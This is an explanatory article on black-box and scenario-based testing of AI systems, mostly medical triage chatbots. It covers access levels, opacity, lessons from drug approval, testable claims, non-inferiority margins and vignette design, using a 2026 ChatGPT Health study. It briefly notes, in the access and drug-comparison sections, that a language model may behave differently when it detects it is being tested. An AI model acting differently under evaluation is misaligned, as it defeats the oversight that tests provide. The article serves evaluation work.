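# Black-box and scenario-based evaluation of AI systems

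## What black-box and scenario testing are, and how medicine came to rely on them

Black-box evaluation judges an AI system by what it does, without using any knowledge of how it works inside. The evaluator chooses the inputs, records the system's outputs and actions, and draws conclusions from them. Scenario-based evaluation does this with constructed situations rather than bare questions. The evaluator sets up a context, a task and perhaps a complication, and observes how the system handles them. A tester of a health chatbot might write to it as a 58-year-old man with a tight chest and an aching jaw who would rather not bother anyone, then check whether the reply tells him to go to an emergency department. Vehicle regulators do something similar with traffic situations, and medical schools have for decades examined students using people acting as patients.

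A modern AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators always have to infer behaviour nobody has seen from a sample of behaviour they have observed. Medicine has long faced a version of this problem in examining doctors and approving drugs.

### Levels of access

Terms such as "black-box" come from software testing and computer security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted them to AI and added two levels, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". Their scheme uses several technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Fine-tuning means training the model further.

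| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the evaluator's choosing, and the outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches that use outputs alone |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as selected activations or the probabilities behind each output | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run indirectly, with no copying of weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
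| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Review of data and methods, tests aimed at what the developer missed |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels, since an evaluator can have extensive documentation and still be able to interact with the system only through a text box. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) applies the four levels from black-box to white-box to general-purpose models.

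Black-box access is the weakest of these, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit. It provides evidence about the specific system in question, and the same test still works after the developer replaces the architecture, provided the inputs and outputs keep their form. An auditor checking for discrimination can also submit the same job application to hiring software a thousand times, which isn't possible with human recruiters. The paper goes too far, though, in treating the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. They match only if the test inputs resemble what real users send and the system behaves the same way when it has signs that it is being tested.

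### Why the weights do not explain the model

"Black box" can also mean a function too complicated for any human to understand, regardless of who has access to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for these functions and for proprietary ones. A proprietary function may be a short formula kept secret, while the workings of a large language model remain obscure even when anyone can download its weights.

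The reason lies in how developers make such models. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the calculation. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, a little at a time, to reduce the error on a large set of examples, so nobody writes a rule about, for example, chest pain. The result is a list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, with no explanation of what each one does.

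*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. "Training opacity" means that experts cannot explain how the data produced the model's weights; the process is so sensitive that presenting the same data in a different order can change the result. "Inference opacity" means that they cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output, because the calculation involves more parameters than anyone can hold in mind. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) notes that mathematicians also had no widely accepted explanation for why very large networks, which can effectively memorise their training examples, still do well on new ones.

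A developer with the complete weights can run experiments on the model's internals that an outsider cannot, and these may add a good deal to a behavioural test. But the developer has no readable specification to check the model against, and has to learn much of what it does by testing it.

### The model and the product

A health app built on an AI model also includes the operator's standing instructions to the model, any tools the model can use (such as a search engine or an appointment system), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and an interface. The app's results depend on its users too, who may leave out an important symptom.

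Testing the bare model and testing the product can give different results, and it is hard to tell from outside which part of the product produced a result. Casper and colleagues give the example of filters, which an evaluator with only black-box access cannot study separately from the model. If a dangerous request is refused, the model may have declined it, or a filter may have blocked it before the model could respond. The evaluator needs to know which happened to predict whether a rephrased request would get through.

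Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the retinal photographs ungradable. Testing the model on good photographs could not have revealed this problem, however many were used.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare*, build the distinction into a procedure for hospitals. Their example is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would take patients through the information they need before agreeing to surgery. The hospital first asks whether the technology is robust enough to justify using it at all, and evidence from outside medicine can count here. If it is, the hospital then looks separately at what could go wrong on the ward, such as incompatible equipment, untrained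 staff or a poor fit with daily work, before weighing harms against benefits.

### Four formats from medicine

The simplest medical format is the vignette, a short written case to which a person or system responds once. It measures judgement on a fixed set of facts. Michigan Engineering describes a study in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used X-ray vignettes to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. They also saw ratings from an AI model, and a random half saw explanations of those ratings.

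A standardised patient is a person trained to portray the same patient consistently for every examinee, so that examiners can assess what each examinee asks, what they notice and how they break bad news in a live encounter. In the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates go through a series of scored stations, many with standardised patients, which test a range of clinical skills under similar conditions for everyone. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) used four stations from a mock paediatric OSCE at the University of Leeds, including one with a mother who fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism and another with a teenage girl who has harmed herself. Because actors are expensive to train and schedule, the researchers had ChatGPT play the patient, the student and the examiner. Clinicians who read the transcripts found that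 the simulated patients changed their minds more easily than real ones do.

A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and compares their outcomes. Grote explains that chance assignment makes age, severity of disease and other starting conditions statistically independent of who gets the treatment. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the treatment's average effect.

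Vignettes, standardised patients and OSCEs test people who make decisions, while trials test interventions. An AI system that advises patients is partly a decision-maker and partly an intervention, so its evaluators borrow from both traditions. OSCE examiners mark what students say and do, and trials measure whether patients get better, but neither examines the internal processes that produce those results.

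### Approval without a known mechanism

Regulators have approved drugs on this kind of evidence when nobody could say how they worked. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is a well-documented case. John Cade first reported its effect on mania in about a dozen patients some 75 years ago. Belmaker (2025) writes in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that Cade had reached the idea through speculations about uric acid that later proved completely false. The United States approved lithium in 1970. Hikma Pharmaceuticals (2022), one of the manufacturers, still states on its current US label that the "mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown".

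In one eight-week trial described on the same label, investigators randomised 81 children and adolescents to lithium or placebo. Scores on a standard mania scale fell by 12.9 points on lithium and 7.3 on placebo, an estimated difference of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.5). *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews many proposed mechanisms, ranging from electrolytes and cell signalling to the immune system and biological rhythms. Belmaker thinks that much of the biochemistry has not been replicated and that none of it amounts to a proven mechanism.

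Lithium is a less reassuring precedent than it first appears. Belmaker points out that the trials of the 1960s and 1970s had fewer patients and weaker blinding than today's. Doctors could tolerate not knowing how the drug worked because they controlled its dose and use. Toxic concentrations in the blood begin at about 1.5 milliequivalents per litre, close to the therapeutic range, so patients need regular blood tests. Before psychiatrists adopted such monitoring, cardiologists had recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed.

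### Validation or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London drew on cases like lithium in a 2019 argument about medical AI. People expect experts to justify their advice by citing causes, which is fair in structural engineering, where engineers understand the relevant causes well. Medicine's causal theories are often incomplete, and plausible ones have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed this was false. Machine learning models pick up associations, and explaining those associations may not reveal a cause. London concluded that careful measurement of accuracy should come before explanation, and that preferring a simpler but less accurate system can harm patients' health. In Grote's summary, AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, preferably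 through randomised trials.

One of London's examples illustrates his disagreement with his critics. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network's developers wanted a model they could inspect and correct. London replied that the ranking was accurate for the risk of death under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, such as whom to admit. His reply is good but limited, because it depends on somebody having noticed the asthma pattern. A model would have scored better for using that pattern if its predictions were tested against the same hospital's records.

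Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, criticized explanation methods. Most of these are post hoc, meaning that a separate technique explains the output afterwards, often with a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the resulting "interpretability gap". The map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it found there, so clinicians fill the gap, probably with whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues want clinicians to rely instead on thorough validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

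Experiments support much of the criticism. Grote reports that when researchers compared heat maps from trained and untrained networks, they often found little difference. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat-map tools were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

Some scholars still defend explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw heat maps. Holm appeals to shared decision-making. If a validated system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, a doctor who can say only that the system is usually right has little to offer a patient who wants to know why. Holm's argument seems correct for decisions of this sort, where validation alone is not enough.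 But it gives no reason to skip validation, and the heat-map finding is itself a behavioural result, since the researchers obtained it by measuring how doctors performed.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin accepts that post hoc explanations fail but draws the opposite conclusion from London's. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads the user in the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models whose workings people can follow from the start.

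Rudin calls it a myth that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. More inputs also create more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

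For tasks like this, Rudin's argument is strong, and black-box testing is a poor reason to keep a model that three rules could replace. Her argument applies less well to the systems that now answer patients' questions. Grote observes that recent advances in medical AI have come mainly from deep learning, and Allen and colleagues think interpretability may be impossible for large language models. Nobody has a short list of rules for turning a rambling message about a sick child into a sensible reply. A hospital can decline to use such a system, or limit it to tasks where mistakes do little harm. If it does use one, it will depend heavily on tests of behaviour.

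### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

London argues that AI should meet the same standard as drugs, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Grote objects that an AI model's test results may not transfer to new settings as well as a drug trial's do. When a trial has included the relevant groups of patients, doctors commonly expect its result to hold in ordinary practice, although philosophers dispute how far this is justified. An AI model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras differ or the staff label records differently. Some models that appeared to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

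A drug also acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. Investigators blind patients and doctors because people's expectations affect results. A language model, by contrast, receives the test as input and may respond to signs that it is being tested.

Lithium carbonate has the same formula today as it had in 1970, so a regulator's approval still applies to the same drug. An AI product can change while keeping its name, because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight and an operator can rewrite its instructions. But software is also much cheaper to test than a drug, so an evaluator can rerun a set of scenarios after every update.

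Drugs and general-purpose models differ most in scope. Lithium's label specifies a disorder, a starting dose by body weight, and a blood concentration at which toxicity begins. A general-purpose model accepts any text from anyone, and a user who asks about a rash in the morning may ask about stopping lithium that night. London proposed restricting each system to the specific tasks for which it had been validated. Because a general-purpose model doesn't come with a written indication, as a drug does when it enters a trial, the evaluator has to write one before the results can count as evidence of anything in particular.

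## Stating the claim the test must support

Writing an indication for a general-purpose model is the first step toward a testable claim. The complete claim specifies the exact product version, its intended use, its users, the outcome to count, a comparator, the highest acceptable failure rate, and how confident the evaluator must be that the true rate is no higher. "This health assistant is safe" specifies only the product, and only loosely, so no test result could contradict it.

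In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature of its chatbot. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes written by clinicians (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They prompted the system to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The researchers made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and gender and by adding obstacles to care and remarks that might sway the answer. Sixty-four responses were to clear emergencies, either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the 64 (51.6%), the system recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. The meaning of that figure depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

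### Product, use and outcome

According to the study log, the researchers tested the web version of ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January, running on a model listed as "gpt-5-mini thinking". After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, they tested four more conditions on 27 January. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the product in between, so the two sets of results may describe different systems with the same name.

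*Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says a statement of intended use should give the population, the input data, the output, the setting, who will use the tool and how much the tool will do on its own. For a tool that flags patients at high risk of sepsis, for example, the statement should give the age groups and whether the tool is for intensive care. Most benchmarks lack even a proper statement of the population of interest, according to ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023).

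Developers and evaluators can disagree about a system's intended use. OpenAI had described ChatGPT Health as helping to recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician, but one reviewer doubted that this covered true emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the product accepts urgent questions at any hour and that OpenAI's health benchmark includes emergency referrals. They still agreed to call their study a stress test, which was sensible because a stress test can expose dangerous failures without estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

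The outcome needs an equally exact definition. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same emergency vignettes. When the models answered in free text, half of the responses counted as under-triage. All of those responses advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers put in the "within 24–48 hours" category. Whether same-day advice is a failure for a patient with severe asthma is a clinical question, and evaluators should settle it before they see any answers.

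### Ability and propensity

An ability claim is about what a system can do under favourable conditions, so the evaluator gives the system good instructions, suitable tools and several attempts. A propensity claim is about what the system tends to do in ordinary use, so the evaluator leaves the product as users will find it and runs each scenario many times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed how far a model's ability and propensity can diverge. They gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a single-letter answer and the other allowing free text, with identical medical content. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the single-letter runs, GPT-5.2 in 4, and Gemini 3 Flash in 6, but all three recommended it in all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. All five models therefore had the ability to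 recognise the emergency. The single-letter results measure a propensity, but in a situation that is rare in practice, because few patients ask for a single-letter answer.

Free-text answers did not improve scores in general. On the 60 original vignettes, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 78.7%, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. A propensity claim therefore has to specify the conversation format, since evaluators can't assume that a more natural format will give better or worse results.

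### Presence and absence

A single test can show that a system has an ability or that it can fail. Many tests without a failure do not show that the system never fails, because the next input may differ in a way that matters. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses for the four conditions that Ramaswamy and colleagues added: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. An evaluator who had tested only those conditions would have found no failures, even though the system under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses.

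When a search finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent, the scenarios may have missed it, or the prompts may have failed to draw it out. Running the same scenarios more times does little to rule out the last two. Similarly, one reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses are not really 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or gender hardly affects the output.

The asymmetry has limits. One correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question proves little, because a guess is right a quarter of the time, but one working program for a hard task is strong evidence. A single failure also doesn't reveal its cause. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis notice in 16 of 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of 16 with them, which suggested that the results suppressed the notice. In another, the notice appeared 16 times with laboratory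 results and only 7 times without. The safeguard was clearly unreliable, but the second vignette contradicted the explanation suggested by the first.

Testing can support a claim that a system's failure rate is below some limit, such as 1%, across a defined set of situations. The lower the limit, the more tests the evaluator needs.

### Average and worst case

A claim about average performance needs a sample that matches the mix of cases in real use, while a claim about the worst case needs a deliberate search for difficult cases and a separate limit for each group that matters. Across all the vignettes with one correct answer, 9% of ChatGPT Health's responses under-triaged the patient, but for asthma the figure was 87.5%. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly objects to comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers in aggregate, because human performance varies with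 experience, impairment and conditions.

No test can establish the worst case over every possible input, because that would require showing that no untested input gives a worse result. An evaluator can measure the worst result among named groups if each group has enough cases.

### The system alone and the person using it

Vignettes can support a claim about a system's advice on a fixed set of facts, but not a claim that people make better decisions with the system. Testing the second claim requires one group of people who use the system and a comparison group who do without it. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when real users supplied the information. Users left out details or misread the first reply, and the model sometimes focused too much on a single term.

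### Choosing a comparator

A 5% failure rate might be excellent or terrible, depending on what people would otherwise do. Comparing the assistant with no tool shows whether it improves on people's own judgement. One of the study's reviewers noted that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot, so an assistant that talked them out of calling would do harm that only this comparison would detect. A health service replacing a telephone advice line should compare the assistant with that line. A competent professional is usually a stricter comparator, and may be too strict where patients have no access to one. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored answers against the agreed judgement of three physicians, so their results don't show how often a nurse would have erred on the same vignettes.

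Vehicle rules show how hard it can be to define a comparator. UN regulations require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported in June. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation lists three standards that Britain's Law Commissions had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The government prefers the first, which it regards as stricter than the average, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

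Average human driving is easier to measure. The consultation cites Waymo's finding that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. But crash records do not classify drivers by how careful they are. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained that the standard does not define a baseline or specify how to show equivalence.

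One solution is to use a mathematical model of a driver. An earlier UN rule for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, includes two such models. The simpler one simulates a driver who notices another car cutting in once that car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The simulated driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. The simpler model crashed in three of them, while the other generally braked much earlier than the human drivers had. The sample is somewhat biased against the models because it contains only events in which the human avoided a crash. Even so, a vehicle could outperform the simpler model and still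 hit a car that an ordinary driver had avoided.

The Dutch vehicle authority instead defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, and the UK government proposes a list of observable behaviours. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a UK proposal that manufacturers explain which approach they use. This would make each claim explicit, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard by comparing their systems with different drivers.

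### Non-inferiority margins

No finite sample can show that two failure rates are exactly equal. Trial designers therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new option can be worse and still be acceptable. Let *a* be the assistant's under-triage rate, *n* the nurses' rate and *m* the margin. The evaluator starts by assuming that *a* − *n* is at least *m*, and rejects that assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below *m*.

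Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the assistant misses 9% of emergencies while nurses miss 8%. If each handled 400 separate cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2.9 to 4.9 points, and the assistant would fail. With 2,000 cases each, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 2.7, and it would pass.

The smaller study would also find "no significant difference" between the assistant and the nurses, which people often misread as proof that they are equally good. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this mistake when they found no significant effect of race. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could still have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients, and they wrote that the result did not demonstrate equity.

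Choosing the margin is an ethical and clinical decision. A three-point margin means accepting up to 30 extra missed emergencies per 1,000, perhaps in return for free advice at night. The margin must also be smaller than the comparator's advantage over having no help, or a "non-inferior" assistant could be no better than no help. If developers compare each new product with the previous one, the small losses allowed each time can add up. With a margin of zero, an assistant exactly as good as the nurses would pass only about 2.5% of the time.

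### A worked claim

With illustrative numbers, "this health assistant is safe" might become:

> In at most 5% of cases, version 4.1 of the assistant fails to tell a user whose symptoms need emergency care to seek it immediately. The claim covers adults in the United States who write in English about new symptoms of their own. It excludes children, pregnancy, suicidal crises, questions about medicine doses and people asking for somebody else. The assistant's failure rate is also at most 2 percentage points above that of telephone triage nurses handling the same cases, and at most 15% for each condition on an agreed list. The upper end of each 95% confidence interval must not exceed the corresponding limit.

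This is a propensity claim about the assistant's advice, and it doesn't cover whether users follow it. The 5% limit prevents the assistant from passing merely because the nurses did badly, and the 15% limit prevents a good average from hiding another asthma problem. The nurses and the assistant should have the same opportunity to ask questions.

Before the test, physicians must decide which cases are emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now" for suspected appendicitis and for bleeding in the upper gut. If the physicians here classed both conditions as emergencies, the answer "within 24–48 hours" would fail in this test, although it passed in that study.

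The assistant could satisfy the whole claim by sending everyone to hospital, so the claim also needs a limit on over-triage. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have monitored at home.

Excluding people from the claim doesn't stop them from using the product. A parent will still ask about a feverish baby. The developer has to either make the assistant redirect such users or write and test a separate claim for them. Suicidal crises need their own claim in any case, because the right response may be a crisis line rather than an emergency department.

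### Thresholds and cases chosen afterwards

Pre-specification means recording the claim, the cases, the scoring rule and the analysis before running the test. If the limit is fixed at 5% beforehand, an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass about 2.5% of the time. If a team instead sets the limit after seeing the results, for example by announcing 10% after seeing an upper bound of 8%, no product can fail the test.

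Choosing the cases afterwards has a similar effect. The figures below all come from the supplementary data of Ramaswamy and colleagues.

| Cases counted | Under-triaged responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 128 | 0% |
| All original cases with one correct answer | 43 of 480 | 9.0% |
| All six emergencies together | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
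| Asthma alone | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |

The 9% figure makes performance look especially good because 128 of its 480 responses concern patients who could stay at home, and who therefore cannot be under-triaged. The researchers pre-specified eight hypotheses about race, gender, access to care and remarks that could sway the triage, but none set a limit for emergency under-triage. Their distinction between classic emergencies and those that depend on how an illness is progressing came from the extra tests, so it is a plausible explanation that now needs testing on new conditions.

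A medical exam score is a worse substitute because it does not measure the outcome in the claim. An assistant could score 90% and make all its mistakes on emergencies. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji said that researchers favour exams because they are easy to obtain, and that multiple-choice questions do not indicate even real doctors' performance. In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues cited research in which models scored 84–90% on knowledge tests but 45–69% on practice-based assessments. A developer who reports the exam score has changed the claim from how the assistant treats people in an emergency to how much medical knowledge it can recall.

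## Writing the scenarios

After deciding which claim to test, an evaluator has to turn it into situations. The example claim about a health assistant requires scenarios about adults with new symptoms, some of whom need emergency care. Someone must decide what each person tells the assistant, what they leave out, and what a correct reply would be. Examiners in medicine have long had a routine for this, and evaluators of AI systems have borrowed most of it.

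### From blueprint to finished case

The routine starts with a blueprint, which is a grid showing the topics and skills the test must sample and the number of cases for each. *Students' performance in the different clinical skills assessed in OSCE* describes a medical faculty that used one to set how many exam stations covered each skill and how the stations were spread over the course. Reviewers in the department and the wider faculty then vetted the questions. For the health assistant, the rows could be the agreed emergency conditions, and the columns could be things that make an emergency hard to recognise, such as a vague description or a symptom the user mentions only when asked.

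Patient records are one source of cases. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real visits to general practitioners. Two senior physicians reviewed the records and kept 2,428 cases. They required that the evidence support the diagnosis and the treatment be suitable or, for referred patients, that the referral be necessary. A language model, instructed to copy only findings stated in the record, then converted each one into a structured file. The researchers removed diagnoses and treatment advice, which would have given away the answer, and checked every file against the original record. Records have gaps, though. If the tested model orders a blood test that the original doctor didn't, the simulation can only reply that the result is unavailable.

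An expected answer is easier to defend when it is based on guidelines. Ramaswamy and colleagues tied the scenarios in their ChatGPT Health study to 75 guideline citations from 56 professional societies. Cases written this way tend to be tidy because guidelines describe diseases rather than how people talk about them.

Incidents and hazard analysis lead to cases that the other two sources might miss. An incident is a failure that has already happened, in this product or a similar one. In a hazard analysis, the evaluator starts from a harm, such as a diabetic patient dying at home of ketoacidosis, and works backwards through the replies that could contribute to it. The assistant might accept the user's theory of a stomach bug, for example, or never ask about vomiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a wider problem by following up an incident of their own. After a crisis notice failed to appear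 in one vignette about suicidal thoughts, they wrote five more scenarios on the subject, for seven in all, each with and without test results. The notice appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes, including just one of the six in which the patient had thought of a method.

Experts then set the expected response, preferably without seeing each other's answers or the system's. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians separately assigned each vignette a level of urgency. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, they accepted either, and half of the vignettes were "edge cases" of this kind. The physicians judged separately, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls them independent, but all three were among the study's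 authors, and one had compiled the clinical literature for every scenario. Outside physicians might have agreed less.

Piloting shows whether a case works as its writers intended. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) used a template for each case. The template specified the patient's main concern, the few facts the patient would volunteer, what the patient would reveal only on request, the true diagnosis, and some dangerous alternatives that a doctor could rule out only by asking the right questions. The team then acted the cases out to remove accidental clues, even out the difficulty, and confirm that a competent doctor could discover the essential findings.

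A blind interview is another good check. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), psychology experts interviewed simulated patients and wrote down their diagnoses before seeing the source material. If experts can't reach the intended diagnosis, a model's failure to reach it is weak evidence against the model. The writers revise such cases, then finalize the cases and the scoring rules before the real test.

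The last decision is how much to publish. Ramaswamy and colleagues committed to releasing all their prompts and responses, which lets anyone check their work. But a developer can train on published cases, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other data. If a later version of ChatGPT Health handles the same asthma vignette correctly, it may have learned about asthma or only about that vignette. Medical schools have the same problem with students who compare notes, so they keep banks of cases and rotate them. An evaluator can publish the blueprint, the template and some sample cases, and hold back matched cases for retesting. However, cases sent to a model on the developer's servers are no longer fully secret, so the evaluator also needs an agreement on how the developer may use them.

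### Choosing a format

Vignettes, acted patients and simulated users differ in realism, control and the amount of work they require. Five members of Ramaswamy's team collected 960 responses in three days. Shah and colleagues took from October 2025 to February 2026 to complete 120 acted consultations. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,100 conversations between models playing doctors and a model playing patients.

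| Format | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written vignette | Low: the facts arrive complete and in order, and the system replies once | High: the writer can change one phrase and nothing else | Low, apart from expert time for writing and checking |
| Acted patient | Highest of the three: live speech and movement, though the illness is pretended | Moderate: actors differ, and each varies from one performance to the next | High: recruitment, training, scheduling and scoring |
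| Simulated user | Uneven: plausible content, but often unlike real users in length, manner and reactions | High on paper, but the model may invent facts or ignore its role | Low per conversation, plus the cost of checking the simulator |

A vignette also supplies relevant facts that the system would otherwise have to gather. Chen and colleagues first gave 16 models all the clinical evidence and asked only for a diagnosis and treatment, then made the models obtain progressively more of the evidence themselves. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points when the models had to question the patient, and by 7.0 points when they had to choose tests. A good vignette score is therefore weak evidence that a product will work well when its users leave out relevant facts.

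### Written cases: the ChatGPT Health study

Vignettes are best for isolating the effect of a single detail, as in the ChatGPT Health study that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. The team wrote 30 clinical stories, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team then made 16 variants of each version by combining four factors with two settings each: race, gender, a minimising remark (from a relative or friend, for example) and an obstacle to care (such as having no insurance). They ran every variant in a new conversation so that nothing carried over.

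This design isolates the effect of each feature. For example, eight of a vignette's 16 versions contain the minimising remark and eight do not. Each group of eight has four men and four women, four Black and four white patients, and four patients with an obstacle to care and four without. The medical facts are the same in all 16. If the two groups get different advice on average, the cause must be the remark or random variation in the system's output. The same 16 responses can be regrouped to test the effect of race, gender or the obstacle. In real conversations, these features are harder to separate, since a patient without insurance may also describe symptoms differently or wait longer before asking.

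The method depends on how each change is worded. The prompts mentioned race for Black patients but not for white patients, so the comparison combines the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all. Including the word "white" in the other prompts would have separated the two effects.

Accuracy was lowest at the two ends of the scale. The under-triage rate for clear emergencies was 52%, and accuracy was only 35% for patients who could stay at home, compared with 77% for those who should see a doctor within 24–48 hours and 93% for those who should do so within weeks. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases are rare in the training data. That is possible, but they did not test it, and a general preference for the middle options in a list of four would produce the same pattern.

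The responses also included a short explanation, which helps to show what went wrong. In the asthma case, the system correctly noted that raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor ventilation, but then wrongly offered reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Among responses to the same vignette, the system's stated confidence did not predict whether an answer was right.

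Including test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy on cases with one correct answer from 55% to 78%. Most of the improvement came from patients who could stay at home. The system over-triaged them in 95% of responses without such data and 34% with it. Users at home seldom have laboratory results, so the combined figure probably overstates the system's accuracy on the mild complaints they are most likely to ask about.

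In borderline cases, adding the minimising remark raised the share of responses that departed from the system's baseline recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), whereas the raw counts give only about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same vignette, and such a figure exceeds the raw one when some vignettes are much more sensitive than others. In clear cases, the remark had no significant effect on under-triage.

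This is good evidence that an irrelevant comment can change the advice, but weaker evidence that it makes the advice dangerous. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In most cases, then, the comment moved the answer between two acceptable levels or towards too much care.

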